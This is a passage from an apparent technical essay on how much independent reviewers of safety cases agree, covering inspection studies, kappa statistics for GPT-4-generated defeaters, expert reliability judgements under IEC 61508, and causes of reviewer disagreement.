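It isn't clear which of these errors is larger in the safety cases, because nobody knows the true totals. A usability study that Lewis and Sauro describe allows a partial check, because it had four evaluators rather than two. They listed 14, 17, 21 and 26 problems in the same interface. The capture-recapture estimates from the six pairs of evaluators range from about 24 to about 46. The two evaluators with the longest lists found 33 different problems between them, so three of the six estimates are too low unless some of those problems were false alarms. The other three could also be too low.

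The total number of defects estimated from two short lists is too unstable to support a decision such as stopping the review because only two defects are left. A small overlap between the lists is still a reason to bring in a third reviewer.

### Inspections of software requirements and user interfaces

Evidence from software engineering suggests that safety arguments are not unusual in this respect. Before programmers write a large system, a team looks for faults in the requirements document, which describes what the software must do. In *N-Fold inspection*, Johnny Martin and W. T. Tsai proposed giving the same document to several independent teams and pooling what they find. After a pilot study, they concluded that this was cost-effective and might suit mission-critical software.

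In *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992) planted a known number of faults in a requirements document, so unlike Greenwell and colleagues, they could tell how many each team had missed. Nine teams inspected the document separately. Detection rates were low and varied between teams, and some classes of fault were harder to find than others. The last result is direct evidence against the assumption that all faults are equally easy to find.

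In *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi also found that different teams detect different defects, for both information systems and real-time systems, so several teams together detect more than one team does. One team of three inspectors detected 35% of the defects.

A detection rate like this already implies a small overlap. If two reviewers each find a share $p$ of the defects, independently and with all defects equally easy to find, both find a given defect with probability $p^2$, and at least one of them finds it with probability $2p - p^2$. Expected any-two agreement is then roughly

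$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

With $p$ at 35%, the overlap is 21%. With $p$ at 25%, it is 14%, the same as in the RVSM case. Two reviewers who would accept every item on each other's lists could therefore produce lists as different as those of A and B if each missed three quarters of the defects. A small overlap is equally consistent with reviewers who apply different standards and with reviewers who share the same standards but are not very thorough. The only way to tell these apart is to show each reviewer what the other found.

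Usability researchers call the same pattern the "evaluator effect", and Hertzum and Jacobsen did the early research on it. In the study with four evaluators, any-two agreement averaged 41%, and individual pairs ranged from 25% to 48%. In a second study by Lewis and Sauro, four evaluators watched the same 24 silent videos of people attempting a task on an airline's website, and any-two agreement still averaged only 34%.

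These figures are higher than the 14% and 29% for the two air traffic cases, which might be because a user's wrong click is easier to notice than a missing premise. But the studies used different rules for matching and counting problems, and in the RVSM case the choice of rules could change the result from 7% to 52%. The comparison supports little more than the conclusion that trained people who inspect the same thing separately commonly share less than half of their findings.

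### Whether a given objection is a good one

Reviewers A and B seem to have accepted nearly all of each other's notes once they saw them. Greenwell and colleagues report only one withdrawal, the one in the Opalinus Clay case. This suggests that the lists differed mostly because one reviewer had missed items the other found, not because they disagreed about them. However, they were colleagues who wanted a complete list of fallacies, so neither had much reason to dispute an item.

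Peter Ladkin published a critique of the same RVSM safety case, arguing that it does not show that the risk stays below the target level when the aircraft's collision avoidance equipment is included. In November 2002, he met three Eurocontrol managers in Brussels for about three hours. Ladkin reports in *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case* that they believed he had misunderstood both the argument and the data behind it. Everyone at the meeting knew what the objection was, so the disagreement did not arise because someone had overlooked a defect. But the managers were defending their own work, so the meeting does not show how two independent reviewers would have judged the point.

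Measuring agreement between reviewers requires two people to rate the same objections separately. Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) produced such ratings in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, which tested whether a language model can help authors find doubts about their own safety cases. They had GPT-4 generate these doubts, called defeaters, for parts of two industrial cases. One was for a car's adaptive cruise control, and the other was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, from damage by its own beam. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) later calculated how well the human reviewers had agreed.

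Each defeater states what the flaw is, where in the argument it lies, and why it matters. The reviewers rated each of these parts 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was there but generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One defeater for the cruise control is that its "black box" radar and machine learning may not keep a safe distance. The reason given, which got a 2, is that one may not be able to predict or prevent the system's failures without understanding how it works inside. A defeater for the collider is that the argument relies entirely on one monitoring system to detect beam loss. The reason given, which got a 1, is that the system might fail to give a timely warning. The opposite ratings would be easy to defend, since the worry about black boxes applies to almost any machine learning system.

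Cohen's kappa for the two reviewers was as follows:

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where it lies | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

In both cases, reviewers agreed most on where the flaw lies and least on why it matters. This makes sense because a reader can often check the location by looking up a claim's number, but must judge whether a reason is good enough. Strigini would probably expect this pattern.

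The negative figure looks alarming, so it helps to work through it. The reviewers gave the same "why" rating to 42 of the 75 cruise control defeaters, so $p_o = 0.56$. The first reviewer gave one 0, 19 ones and 55 twos, and the second gave one 0, 24 ones and 50 twos. The agreement expected by chance is therefore

$$p_e = \frac{1 \times 1 + 19 \times 24 + 55 \times 50}{75^2} \approx 0.570$$

and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.560 - 0.570}{1 - 0.570} \approx -0.024$$

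The reviewers agreed 42 times, when chance alone would produce about 43 agreements. The minus sign is not meaningful, because a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.29 to 0.24 and so includes zero.

Kappa was low partly because both reviewers gave mostly twos, which makes chance agreement ($p_e$) high. If they had used the three ratings equally often, $p_e$ would have been 0.33, and the same 56% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.34. But even with the skew, kappa could have reached 0.84, because the reviewers could have agreed on as many as 70 defeaters without changing how often each of them used each rating.

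One can see what went wrong by working out the individual ratings from the totals. If both reviewers gave their single 0 to the same defeater, their ratings of the other 74 must look like this:

| | Second reviewer: generic | Second reviewer: specific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: generic | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| First reviewer: specific | 19 | 36 | 55 |
| Total | 24 | 50 | 74 |

Both reviewers called the same reason generic only five times, when chance would give about six. (If the zeros went to different defeaters, the number is five or six.) So knowing that one reviewer found a reason too generic doesn't help predict whether the other did. The two were about equally strict overall, so a difference in strictness doesn't explain their disagreement.

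Ordinary kappa can also be criticized for ignoring how far apart two ratings are, treating a 1 against a 2 the same as a 0 against a 2. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, but it makes almost no difference here. At least 31 of the 33 disagreements were between a 1 and a 2, but chance would also produce mostly near misses. With half credit for ratings one step apart, kappa lies between −0.04 and 0.02, depending on how the zeros were distributed.

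Weighting might matter more for the "where" ratings. Among 42 cruise control defeaters that Rohlinger and colleagues set aside because the reviewers had mostly disagreed about them, the first reviewer rated the location 0 ten times and the second did so once. Perhaps one reviewer wanted a claim number and the other accepted a description. A clearer instruction could probably fix such disagreement. Rohlinger and colleagues used this subset to test an automatic classifier, and they report kappas as low as −0.50 for the reviewers' ratings of it. Because the subset was selected for disagreement, those kappas don't measure how well the reviewers agreed overall.

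The published counts of defeaters differ by one. Viger and colleagues report 171. Rohlinger and colleagues give 171 in one place and 172 in another, and their ratings cover 172 (75 for the cruise control and 97 for the collider). One extra defeater would hardly change the kappas. The number of reviewers is also unclear. Rohlinger and colleagues analyse two, but Viger (2025), in slides also titled *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, mentions three. If a third person helped to settle differences, the kappas don't reflect this.

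A more serious limit is that these ratings mostly concern how well an objection is expressed, and a specific objection can still be wrong. According to Viger, about 52% of the defeaters gave concrete information in all three parts, but the developers of the two safety cases confirmed only 25% as reasonable doubts or real errors. Nobody seems to have asked two independent experts to judge whether the same defeaters are justified, although that is closer to what a reviewer has to decide before sending a case back. No reviewer rated the same defeater twice, so some of the disagreement over reasons may come from individual reviewers being unsure what counts as "generic" and rating similar reasons differently from one day to the next.

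## Whether reviewers reach the same confidence

Two reviewers who find the same defects still have to decide how strongly to believe the top claim. If the claim is about reliability, they can express that belief as numbers, which are easier to compare than lists of defects.

### Twelve experts and one safety function

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked 12 experts from several European countries to judge the same safety function of a system. All knew safety-rated systems, and some had developed or assessed them for many years. The system came from a public case study by Cemsis, a European nuclear research project.

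Each expert judged the function's probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that a safety function fails when something calls on it. A shutdown system with a pfd of 0.01 would fail about once in every 100 emergencies. The engineering standard IEC 61508 groups these figures into safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
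| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The experts gave their judgements in four phases:

1. after a 20-minute presentation on the system and the safety function;
2. after each expert had asked for more information and received whatever was available, individually;
3. after a presentation to the whole group of everything that any of them had received;
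4. after a Delphi phase, in which they could discuss their decisions with one another.

This is a good design for finding out why experts disagree. In phase 2, they might disagree because they know different things. By phase 3, they have all had the same information, so any remaining disagreement must come from how they interpret it. Phase 4 tests whether discussion resolves that disagreement.

Bloomfield and colleagues don't report the phases separately, but they say the experts seemed to fall into two groups. Three "doubters" estimated a very high failure rate for the system, while "the group" was about 90% confident that the system was in SIL 2 or better, with a resulting probability of failure on demand of 0.01.

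"The group" almost certainly means the other nine. The sentence that introduces the results is about them, and the numbers hardly fit all 12 experts. If all 12 had averaged a pfd of 0.01, the three doubters could have averaged at most 0.04, which is an ordinary SIL 1 figure and not a very high failure rate.

A quarter of the experts rejected a claim that the rest held with about 90% confidence. That fraction is a rough estimate because there were only 12 experts. The 95% confidence interval for the share of doubters among similar experts runs from about 5% to 57%.

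It matters a lot which phase these results describe. If they come from the last one, three experts kept their doubts after seeing everything the others saw and hearing the others' reasons. If they come from the first, the split might have disappeared by the end of the day. Bloomfield and colleagues don't seem to have published a fuller account, perhaps because they weren't studying disagreement and used the experiment mainly to make an assumption about the shape of experts' beliefs more plausible. The experts also heard a presentation instead of reading a safety case. Nobody asked them to judge the same system again later, so some of the spread may be inconsistency within each expert.

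### The same confidence with different expected failure rates

The nine experts were 90% confident in SIL 2 or better but arrived at a pfd of 0.01, on the border with SIL 1. This is because the 0.01 is a mean over all the values they thought possible, and a small chance of a bad system can account for most of a mean.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 90% chance that the pfd is 0.003, in the middle of SIL 2, and a 10% chance that it is 0.073. The mean is

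$$0.9 \times 0.003 + 0.1 \times 0.073 = 0.01$$

Nearly three quarters of the mean comes from the case the expert thinks unlikely. The mean is still the right figure for many decisions, because it is the expert's probability that the system will fail the next time somebody needs it.

Two reviewers can therefore report the same confidence and disagree about the risk. Suppose both are 90% confident in SIL 2 or better, and both put the pfd at 0.003 if they are right. If they are wrong, one puts it at 0.02 and the other at 0.5. Their expected pfds are then about 0.005 and 0.053, a more than tenfold difference that the two 90% figures do not show.

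Bloomfield and colleagues studied the effect with a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail towards high failure rates. In this model the mean is $e^{1.5\sigma^2}$ times the most likely value, where $\sigma$ measures the spread. They kept the most likely pfd at 0.003 and widened the curve. When confidence in SIL 2 or better fell to about 67%, the mean reached 0.01 and crossed into SIL 1, although confidence in SIL 1 or better was still 99.9%. On the same curve, 90% confidence in SIL 2 or better would correspond to a mean of only about 0.005. The nine experts evidently gave more weight to very bad outcomes than this curve does.

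Safety assessors have a rule of thumb that if the evidence points to SIL 2 but they are unsure, they call the system SIL 1. Bloomfield and colleagues think their model supports this, and suggest lowering the level by about two when the argument rests mainly on expert judgement and on the developer having followed a prescribed process. An assessor who lowers the level and one who doesn't will report different levels even if they believe the same things about the system. The edition of IEC 61508 that Bloomfield and colleagues examined doesn't settle whether to lower it, because it has no explicit requirement for confidence in a SIL, although it requires 70% confidence for some hardware data.

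### A small difference in doubt

Few experts can describe their full probability distribution for the pfd. Many would offer at most one point on it, such as "I am 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.001". Bloomfield and colleagues worked out the worst expected failure rate consistent with a statement like that.

Let $y$ be the limit in the claim and $x$ the reviewer's doubt, meaning the probability that the pfd is above $y$.

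- With probability $1-x$ the claim is true and the pfd is somewhere between 0 and $y$. The worst possibility is that it is exactly $y$, which contributes $(1-x)y$ to the mean.
- With probability $x$ the claim is false and the pfd is somewhere between $y$ and 1. The worst possibility is 1, a system that fails every time, which contributes $x$.

The reviewer's probability of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

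$$(1-x)y + x = x + y - xy$$

For a claim that the pfd is below 0.001, this gives:

| Confidence in the claim | Doubt $x$ | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.101 |

A reviewer who is 99% confident that the system is in SIL 3 or better and one who is 90% confident would both sound confident. But on this worst-case reading, 99% confidence supports only a SIL 1 claim, and 90% confidence falls just short of supporting even that. The nine-point difference in confidence changes the supportable claim almost tenfold.

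Claiming a lower pfd barely reduces either reviewer's bound. If each reviewer kept their own level of confidence but applied it to a pfd below 0.0001, their bounds would be 0.0101 and 0.1001. When reviewers argue about whether the tests support 0.001 or 0.0001, the answer may matter less than how confident each of them is.

The formula also applies when an expert is highly confident that the pfd is below 0.0001 and so treats the weaker claim, that it is below 0.001, as certain. This common informal reasoning works only if the expert has 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. If the target is 0.00001, the confidence has to exceed 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

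One can object that hardly anyone thinks a carefully built system will fail every time if the argument for it turns out to be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, therefore let the assessor replace the 1 with a less extreme worst case, $q_H$. If $p_L$ is the confidence that the claimed limit $q_L$ is correct, the bound becomes

$$p_L \, q_L + (1-p_L)\, q_H$$

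In their example, a reviewer has 99% confidence in a claim of one in a billion, with a worst case, $q_H$, of one in a thousand if the claim is wrong. The bound is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. A second reviewer with 90% confidence would get about one in 10,000. Both bounds are much lower than before, but they still differ by a factor of ten because nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the claim is wrong. The reviewers can now also disagree about $q_H$. If the second reviewer thought it was one in a hundred, the gap would grow to a factor of 100.

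*Probing the Improbable* (2008) applies similar reasoning to the safety report for the Large Hadron Collider. It multiplies the chance that the argument is flawed by the chance of disaster if it is, and adds the result to the stated risk. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed corresponds to $q_H$ and is the hardest term to estimate, so reviewers are likely to differ most on a quantity for which they have little data. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly, which would at least give reviewers a common starting point. In *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (2025), they also recommend "fall-back" arguments, which support a more modest level of safety in case the main argument fails.

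### What happened at Sizewell B

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a disagreement of this kind among experts over Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor that went through licensing in the early 1990s. The reactor's main protection system ran on software, and the plant's safety case originally required it to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 0.0001. The experts had test results, analyses of the software and information about how the developers had worked, but they could not agree that this evidence supported the figure with enough confidence.

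The reviewers never resolved the disagreement. Instead, a review of the safety case for the whole plant found that a claim of 0.001 for the software would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection and could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the software on that basis.

After licensing, extensive testing supported the figure of 0.001 with high confidence. In general, about 4,600 representative demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence in that figure. Testing on that scale can't show who had been right about 0.0001, which would take about ten times as many demands. We also don't know how far apart the experts were. Bishop and colleagues say there were no clear answers about how confident the assessor was in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be.

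### When evidence from operation brings reviewers together

Reviewers' worst-case bounds move closer together as a system works without failing. A system that fails every time can't survive even one demand, so the most pessimistic belief has to become milder after each success. Bishop and colleagues (2011) calculated the new bounds for experts who began with different confidence that the pfd was below 0.0005:

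| Demands without failure | Bound if initially 99% confident | Bound if initially 90% confident | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.100 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 0.00085 | 0.0042 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.0013 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.00054 | 0.00089 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00054 | 1.1 |

After 100 demands, the choice between the two reviewers matters much less than at the start. The calculation assumes that the demands are typical of real use and that somebody would notice every failure. A regulator who has to decide before the system operates won't have this record, unless testing can supply realistic demands. In a talk on their 2024 paper, Bishop and colleagues give the example of a new aircraft type for which there is 90% confidence in an argument that the chance of a mishap is at most one in a million per flight. If the argument is wrong, the chance could be anything up to 1, so the upper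 bound on the chance of a mishap on the first flight is about 0.1.

Two reviewers who seemed to agree can also reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose both are 90% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005, but the first is sure that the software has some faults, while the second is 90% confident that it has none. In the 2011 paper's tables, 1,000 successes bring the first reviewer's bound to 0.00054 and the second's to 0.000039, about 14 times lower. The second reviewer's bound can keep falling with further successes, because a fault-free system would always succeed, but the first's can never fall below the original 0.0005. Reviewers who give only one figure should perhaps also say whether they think the system could be free of faults.

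### Rating an argument in words

Many claims in a safety argument have no natural failure rate, and reviewers may find words easier than probabilities. Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, developed a method called Visual Assessment of Arguments for this purpose. The reviewer rates each premise, and also each warrant, which is the justification for moving from the premises to a conclusion. There are two scales:

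- The decision scale runs from "acceptable" through "tolerable" and "opposable" to "rejectable", and expresses which way the available evidence points.
- The confidence scale runs from "for sure" through "very high", "high", "low" and "very low" confidence to "lack of confidence", and expresses how much evidence is still missing.

For example, a premise might state that a medical device meets a European directive. If good evidence showed this but nobody had formally certified the device yet, Cyra and Górski would rate the premise "with very high confidence acceptable". If substantial but incomplete evidence showed that the device failed one significant requirement, they would rate it "with high confidence opposable".

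The method turns these words into numbers. In the basic version, the six confidence levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and so are the four decision levels. Multiplying the two gives the reviewer's belief in the statement. "With high confidence tolerable" has a confidence of 0.6 and a decision of 2/3, so the belief is 0.4. The other 0.2 of the confidence is disbelief, and the 0.4 needed to reach 1 is uncertainty. The method takes this separation of disbelief from missing evidence from Dempster-Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability.

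A rule then combines the ratings into one for the conclusion. Cyra and Górski have four rules, and the author of the argument chooses which applies. One rule is for premises that are all necessary and together sufficient. With $w$ for the warrant and $a_1$ to $a_n$ for the premises, belief in the conclusion $c$ is

$$Bel(c) = Bel(w) \times Bel(a_1) \times \dots \times Bel(a_n)$$

In the pump case, the claim that the cut-off stops the motor if it turns too fast could rest on two such premises, that a sensor detects the excess speed and that a relay then cuts the power. Suppose one reviewer rates both premises and the warrant "with very high confidence acceptable". Belief in the conclusion is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and the nearest wording is "with high confidence acceptable". If a slightly more cautious reviewer rates all three "with high confidence acceptable", belief is 0.6 × 0.6 ×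 0.6 = 0.216, and the nearest wording is "with very low confidence acceptable". The reviewers differ by one step on each rating but by two on the conclusion (about one and a half before rounding). In a larger argument with several layers of such inferences, a small but consistent difference in caution would grow further.

Under another rule, when two independent arguments support the same conclusion, each "with high confidence acceptable", the result rises to "with very high confidence acceptable".

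### How closely students repeated their own ratings

Cyra and Górski tested three of the rules on 31 final-year Master's students in information technology. This is the student experiment that Graydon and Holloway found when looking for empirical assessments of confidence methods. The students had a good background in logic and mathematics and attended a two-hour lecture on the kind of argument they would assess.

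Each student worked with one rule and received five simple arguments. They rated the warrants themselves, but the experimenters supplied the ratings of the premises (or, for independent arguments, of each argument). The student then rated the conclusion. Each argument came with ten different sets of supplied ratings, chosen at random, so each student made 50 judgements. They then repeated ten of these, also chosen at random.

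Cyra and Górski analysed 24 of the questionnaires. The typical difference between a student's first and repeated answers, measured in steps on each scale, was:

| Type of argument | Students | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent arguments for one conclusion | 8 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| Premises that each cover part of the conclusion | 10 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Premises that are all necessary | 6 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

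These are root-mean-square differences, so large changes count for more than small ones. A figure of 1 could mean that every answer moved by one step, or that a quarter moved by two steps and the rest didn't change. Someone who picked levels at random both times would show differences of about 2.4 steps in confidence and 1.6 in decision. The students were much more consistent than that, but a typical shift of one step could still turn "high confidence" into "low confidence" when the argument hadn't changed.

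This measures how consistent each reviewer is with their own earlier answers, which the results from the 12 experts and from Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers cannot show. It also gives an approximate minimum for disagreement between people, although the true minimum may be higher if students remembered some of their earlier answers.

Cyra and Górski don't report how much the students differed from one another, although students in a group seem to have answered at least some of the same questions. They report how far the students' answers were from the rules' results, after adjusting the spacing of the scales to fit those answers. The typical distance was 0.90 to 1.10 steps in confidence and 0.66 to 0.80 in decision. Since this is close to the students' own inconsistency, they conclude that no rule could have done better on these data.

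That conclusion looks too favourable. A student's answers vary randomly but a formula's predictions don't, so a formula that perfectly predicted each student's typical answer should differ from the student's actual answers by about 1.4 times less than those answers differ from each other. For independent arguments, this would be about 0.73 steps of confidence, but Cyra and Górski found 1.06. The excess could be because the formula fits badly or because students had stable differences in their standards, and the published figures don't show which.

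The seven exclusions also make the students look more alike. Cyra and Górski had good reason to drop one student who had cheated on the repeated questions and some who had left answers out. But they also removed students whose ratings seemed unreasonable, such as those who confidently accepted a conclusion when the premises were rejectable "with high confidence". They identified these students partly by how much their answers differed from the rest of the group's. Removing them makes sense for tuning a formula, but less so for estimating disagreement, because a real review panel may include someone who reasons this way. The paper doesn't report how many of the seven were removed for this reason.

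Supplying the ratings probably removed even more disagreement. The students only had to work out what the supplied ratings implied in a very short argument. A real reviewer also has to decide whether a test report is convincing and whether an assumption is safe.

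## Why reviewers differ: unwritten standards, background and familiarity with the notation

A reviewer needs some idea of what a convincing test report looks like in order to judge one. Guides like the one from Britain's nuclear regulator require "adequate" evidence without defining "adequate", so reviewers may disagree because they interpret the word differently. They may also have different background knowledge, spend different amounts of time on the case, or have different ideas of what the review is for, and some may misread the diagrams.

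Several of these causes can affect the same review, and they need different remedies. A clearer threshold would not help a reviewer who misread the diagram, and two reviewers who want different amounts of testing would still disagree after a course in GSN.

### Unwritten standards

A tacit standard is an unwritten idea of what counts as enough evidence or a good enough argument. If two reviewers have different tacit standards, one may object to a gap that the other notices but accepts.

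In the pump case, the software test report might describe 4,000 simulated infusions in which the motor never ran too fast. Two reviewers both want the chance of overspeeding to be below one in 1,000 per infusion. If the chance were one in 1,000, the probability of 4,000 infusions without overspeeding would be $0.999^{4000} \approx 0.018$, so the tests support the claim with about 98.2% confidence. A reviewer who requires 95% confidence accepts the report, since 3,000 infusions would have been enough, while one who requires 99% sends it back for about 600 more. They agree on every fact in the report, but the author may only see that one wrote "sufficient" and the other "insufficient".

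Safety experts seem to rely heavily on unwritten standards. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) summarises interviews that Nair, Kelly and Jørgensen held with safety experts. Experienced experts often began with an overall opinion about whether the evidence was complete and appropriate. When questioned further, they gave reasons, such as how the evidence was produced, which techniques were used and who did the work. The process varied "substantially from expert to expert", although the paper gives no figures.

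The reason someone gives after reaching a conclusion may be what led them to it, or only the first respectable justification that came to mind. If it is often a justification of this kind, reviewers' written reasons won't fully explain why they disagree. The experts' reasons were also incomplete. Nair and colleagues turned them into a list of factors and compared it with 16 checklists from the aerospace, avionics, railway and defence industries. The checklists contained three factors missing from the list, including whether people had used a software tool within the limits of its qualification.

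Reviewers who agree on the list can still give its items different weights. For example, two reviewers might both give the team behind a test report 90 out of 100 and its tools 40. If the first puts 60% of the weight on the team and 40% on the tools, and the second does the reverse, their overall scores are 70 and 60. With a pass mark of 65, the first reviewer passes the report and the second fails it.

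#### One nuclear assessor's reasoning

In the late 1990s, researchers at City University in London tried to write down the unwritten standards of an assessor who worked on behalf of a safety authority, reviewing computer systems that protect nuclear reactors. *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, 1997) describes the first stage of the work, and *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) describes the second. The researchers drew the assessor's reasoning as a Bayesian belief network, a kind of diagram of linked probabilities that Strigini found both helpful and easy to misread.

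Littlewood and colleagues say the safety argument is usually "mostly in the assessor's mind". The paperwork typically lists the evidence without showing how one item supports or counts against another.

The network covered only the documents that state what the system has to do and how the computer will do it. Even so, it had 28 variables. The assessor could normally observe 15 of them, including the designers' reputation, the commercial pressure to save resources and how thorough the manufacturer's own checks looked. The first two would probably not appear in a GSN diagram, so a colleague who read only the diagram would not know that they had affected the assessor's verdict.

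Many of the probabilities came from the assessor's own experience. For several variables, the assessor counted outcomes in earlier safety cases and then corrected for anything unusual about that small sample. An assessor who has twice seen a weak verification report come before serious trouble will reasonably be stricter about such reports than one who never has. Fenton and colleagues warn that this method is prone to well-known biases.

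They also give results that show how much a single judgement can matter. With several other variables held fixed, the probability in the unfinished network that the computer specification was at least "OK" was about 64%. Rating the manufacturer's verification "good" raised this to 75%, and rating it "unsatisfactory" lowered it to 38%. Because assessors choose that rating by judgement, two who used the same network and probabilities could end up at 75% and 38% if they had different ideas of what a good verification report is. The figures come from an illustration, not a real approval, but they suggest that a difference in one unwritten standard can have a large effect even when reviewers agree on everything else.

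Some of the terms in the network were hard to define. Littlewood and colleagues question whether anyone would know what they meant by calling the requirements for a simple problem "higher quality" than those for a complex one. They expect a single expert to have trouble defining the term, and the problem to be worse between two experts. The network's final grade also combined whether safety problems remained with how clearly the document was written. "OK", for example, meant that the assessor was fairly sure there were no problems but that the presentation left some doubt. Two reviewers could therefore give a document the same grade, one marking it down for a hazard and the other because it was confusing.

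#### How much can experts write down?

These projects partly support both Bloomfield and Rushby, who want the reasoning written down, and Strigini, who doubts that all of it can be. *Assessing Dependability of Safety Critical Systems using Diverse Evidence* (Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, 1998) describes a case study with Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses ships and other engineering. Drawing arguments as networks helped assessors explain their reasoning and led to improvements in the safety case. So experts can write down a good deal more of their reasoning than they usually do.

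Littlewood and colleagues note that questioning experts can lead them to form beliefs they didn't have before. A precise probability from an expert is often just one of a range of similar figures that the expert could not choose between. Some of what looks like an unwritten standard may therefore not exist until someone asks for it, and two experts might then give different answers partly by chance.

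None of these papers compares two assessors who filled in the same network separately, which would have measured how far their standards differed. If unwritten standards cause much of the disagreement, reviewers should still disagree after reading each other's notes, and a reviewer who is strict about one case should also be strict about others. The three doubters among the 12 experts may have differed from the rest because of such standards, but the published results don't show whether they had all the relevant information when they answered.

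### Domain knowledge, logic and role

Reviewers notice what their training and work have taught them to look for, and this alone can make their lists very different. For an invented example, let a pump case contain 10 software defects and 10 clinical ones. A software engineer has a 60% chance of finding each software defect and a 10% chance of finding each clinical one. For a nurse, it is the other way round. On average, two reviewers would then find:

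| Reviewers | Found by both | Found by at least one | Any-two agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two engineers | 3.7 | 10.3 | 36% |
| An engineer and a nurse | 1.2 | 12.8 | 9% |

The mixed pair agrees a quarter as much as the two engineers but finds about a quarter more defects. An organisation that chose reviewers to maximise agreement would pick the two engineers and miss most of the clinical defects.

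#### The developer and the operator

*Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (Kuramitsu, 2015) describes a project in which people with different jobs reviewed each other's arguments. The system was ASPEN, a website where university students write and submit programming exercises. It isn't safety-critical, and its assurance case was an argument that the service was dependable. One company developed the software and another operated the service. Kuramitsu, a computer scientist, owned the service, and an instructor from another institution represented the users.

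The developer first argued that the software met its goals, and the operator, the instructor and Kuramitsu reviewed the argument. Then the operator argued that the service would run properly, and the developer, the instructor and Kuramitsu reviewed that. The GSN diagram went through 10 revisions in the first review and two in the second. Kuramitsu attributes the difference to the reviewers' expertise.

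The operator had more than ten years' experience of running web services and raised nine objections to the developer's argument. One was to the claim that students' work would never be lost, which the developer supported by saying that the software kept the work in a version-controlled store. The operator pointed out that a disk could fail and that there were no backups. There was no time to change the storage, so the operator agreed to make regular backups. An instructor might well not have known to ask about disk failure or backups.

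The instructor and Kuramitsu trusted the operator's claims and raised almost no issues apart from asking for a help desk. Later, the server went down in the middle of a class. The operator took three weeks to find that traffic had grown faster than the system could add servers. The operator had claimed that the service could add servers as needed, but had never tested this with real traffic. The case also assumed that 100 students would work from home, with at most five connected at once, but about 40 students were using the service together in a classroom.

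Lack of expertise explains only part of this. Someone who knows nothing about servers can see that students in a class will log in at the same time, and the instructor was probably the best person to notice it. Kuramitsu had the technical background to question the claim about adding servers, and the developer, who was supposed to review it, presumably did too. People seem to have deferred to the operator's experience. If so, a reviewer's background can affect whose claims they check as well as what they notice.

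The 10 and the two are also hard to compare because they count saved versions of a diagram, and one version can contain several changes. The two reviews also concerned different arguments, and the second may have needed less work. The operator had a strong motive to look for faults, because it would have to run the system even if it was badly built. It often asked for almost more evidence than the developer could provide, so it was applying a stricter standard as well as drawing on different knowledge. Kuramitsu had to mediate, and concluded that people need guidelines to settle such conflicts, but accepts that one case cannot support a definite conclusion.

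#### Other differences in background

Training in logic might matter too. One of Greenwell's two reviewers knew more logic than the other and found more kinds of fallacy, but with only two people this could easily be a coincidence.

Safety specialists mostly think about accidents, while security specialists think about attackers. A security specialist reviewing the pump might ask who can change the dose over the hospital network, a question a safety specialist might never consider. There seems to be no published experiment in which both kinds of specialist reviewed the same argument separately.

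Practitioners believe that varied reviewers help. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine people with six to 25 years' experience, including two assessors from an American federal agency. Seven recommended a stronger process that involves several groups, including outside reviewers. One software developer wanted reviewers who were not software developers. These recommendations are based on experience, and the study did not measure what extra reviewers found.

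A small experiment could test whether background explains why reviewers differ. Four engineers and four nurses would review the same case separately, giving 12 pairs from the same profession and 16 mixed pairs. If background matters, any-two agreement should be clearly higher in the same-profession pairs. Reviewers should also accept most of each other's objections once they see them, because they missed them through lack of knowledge, not because they applied a different standard.

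### Reading the notation

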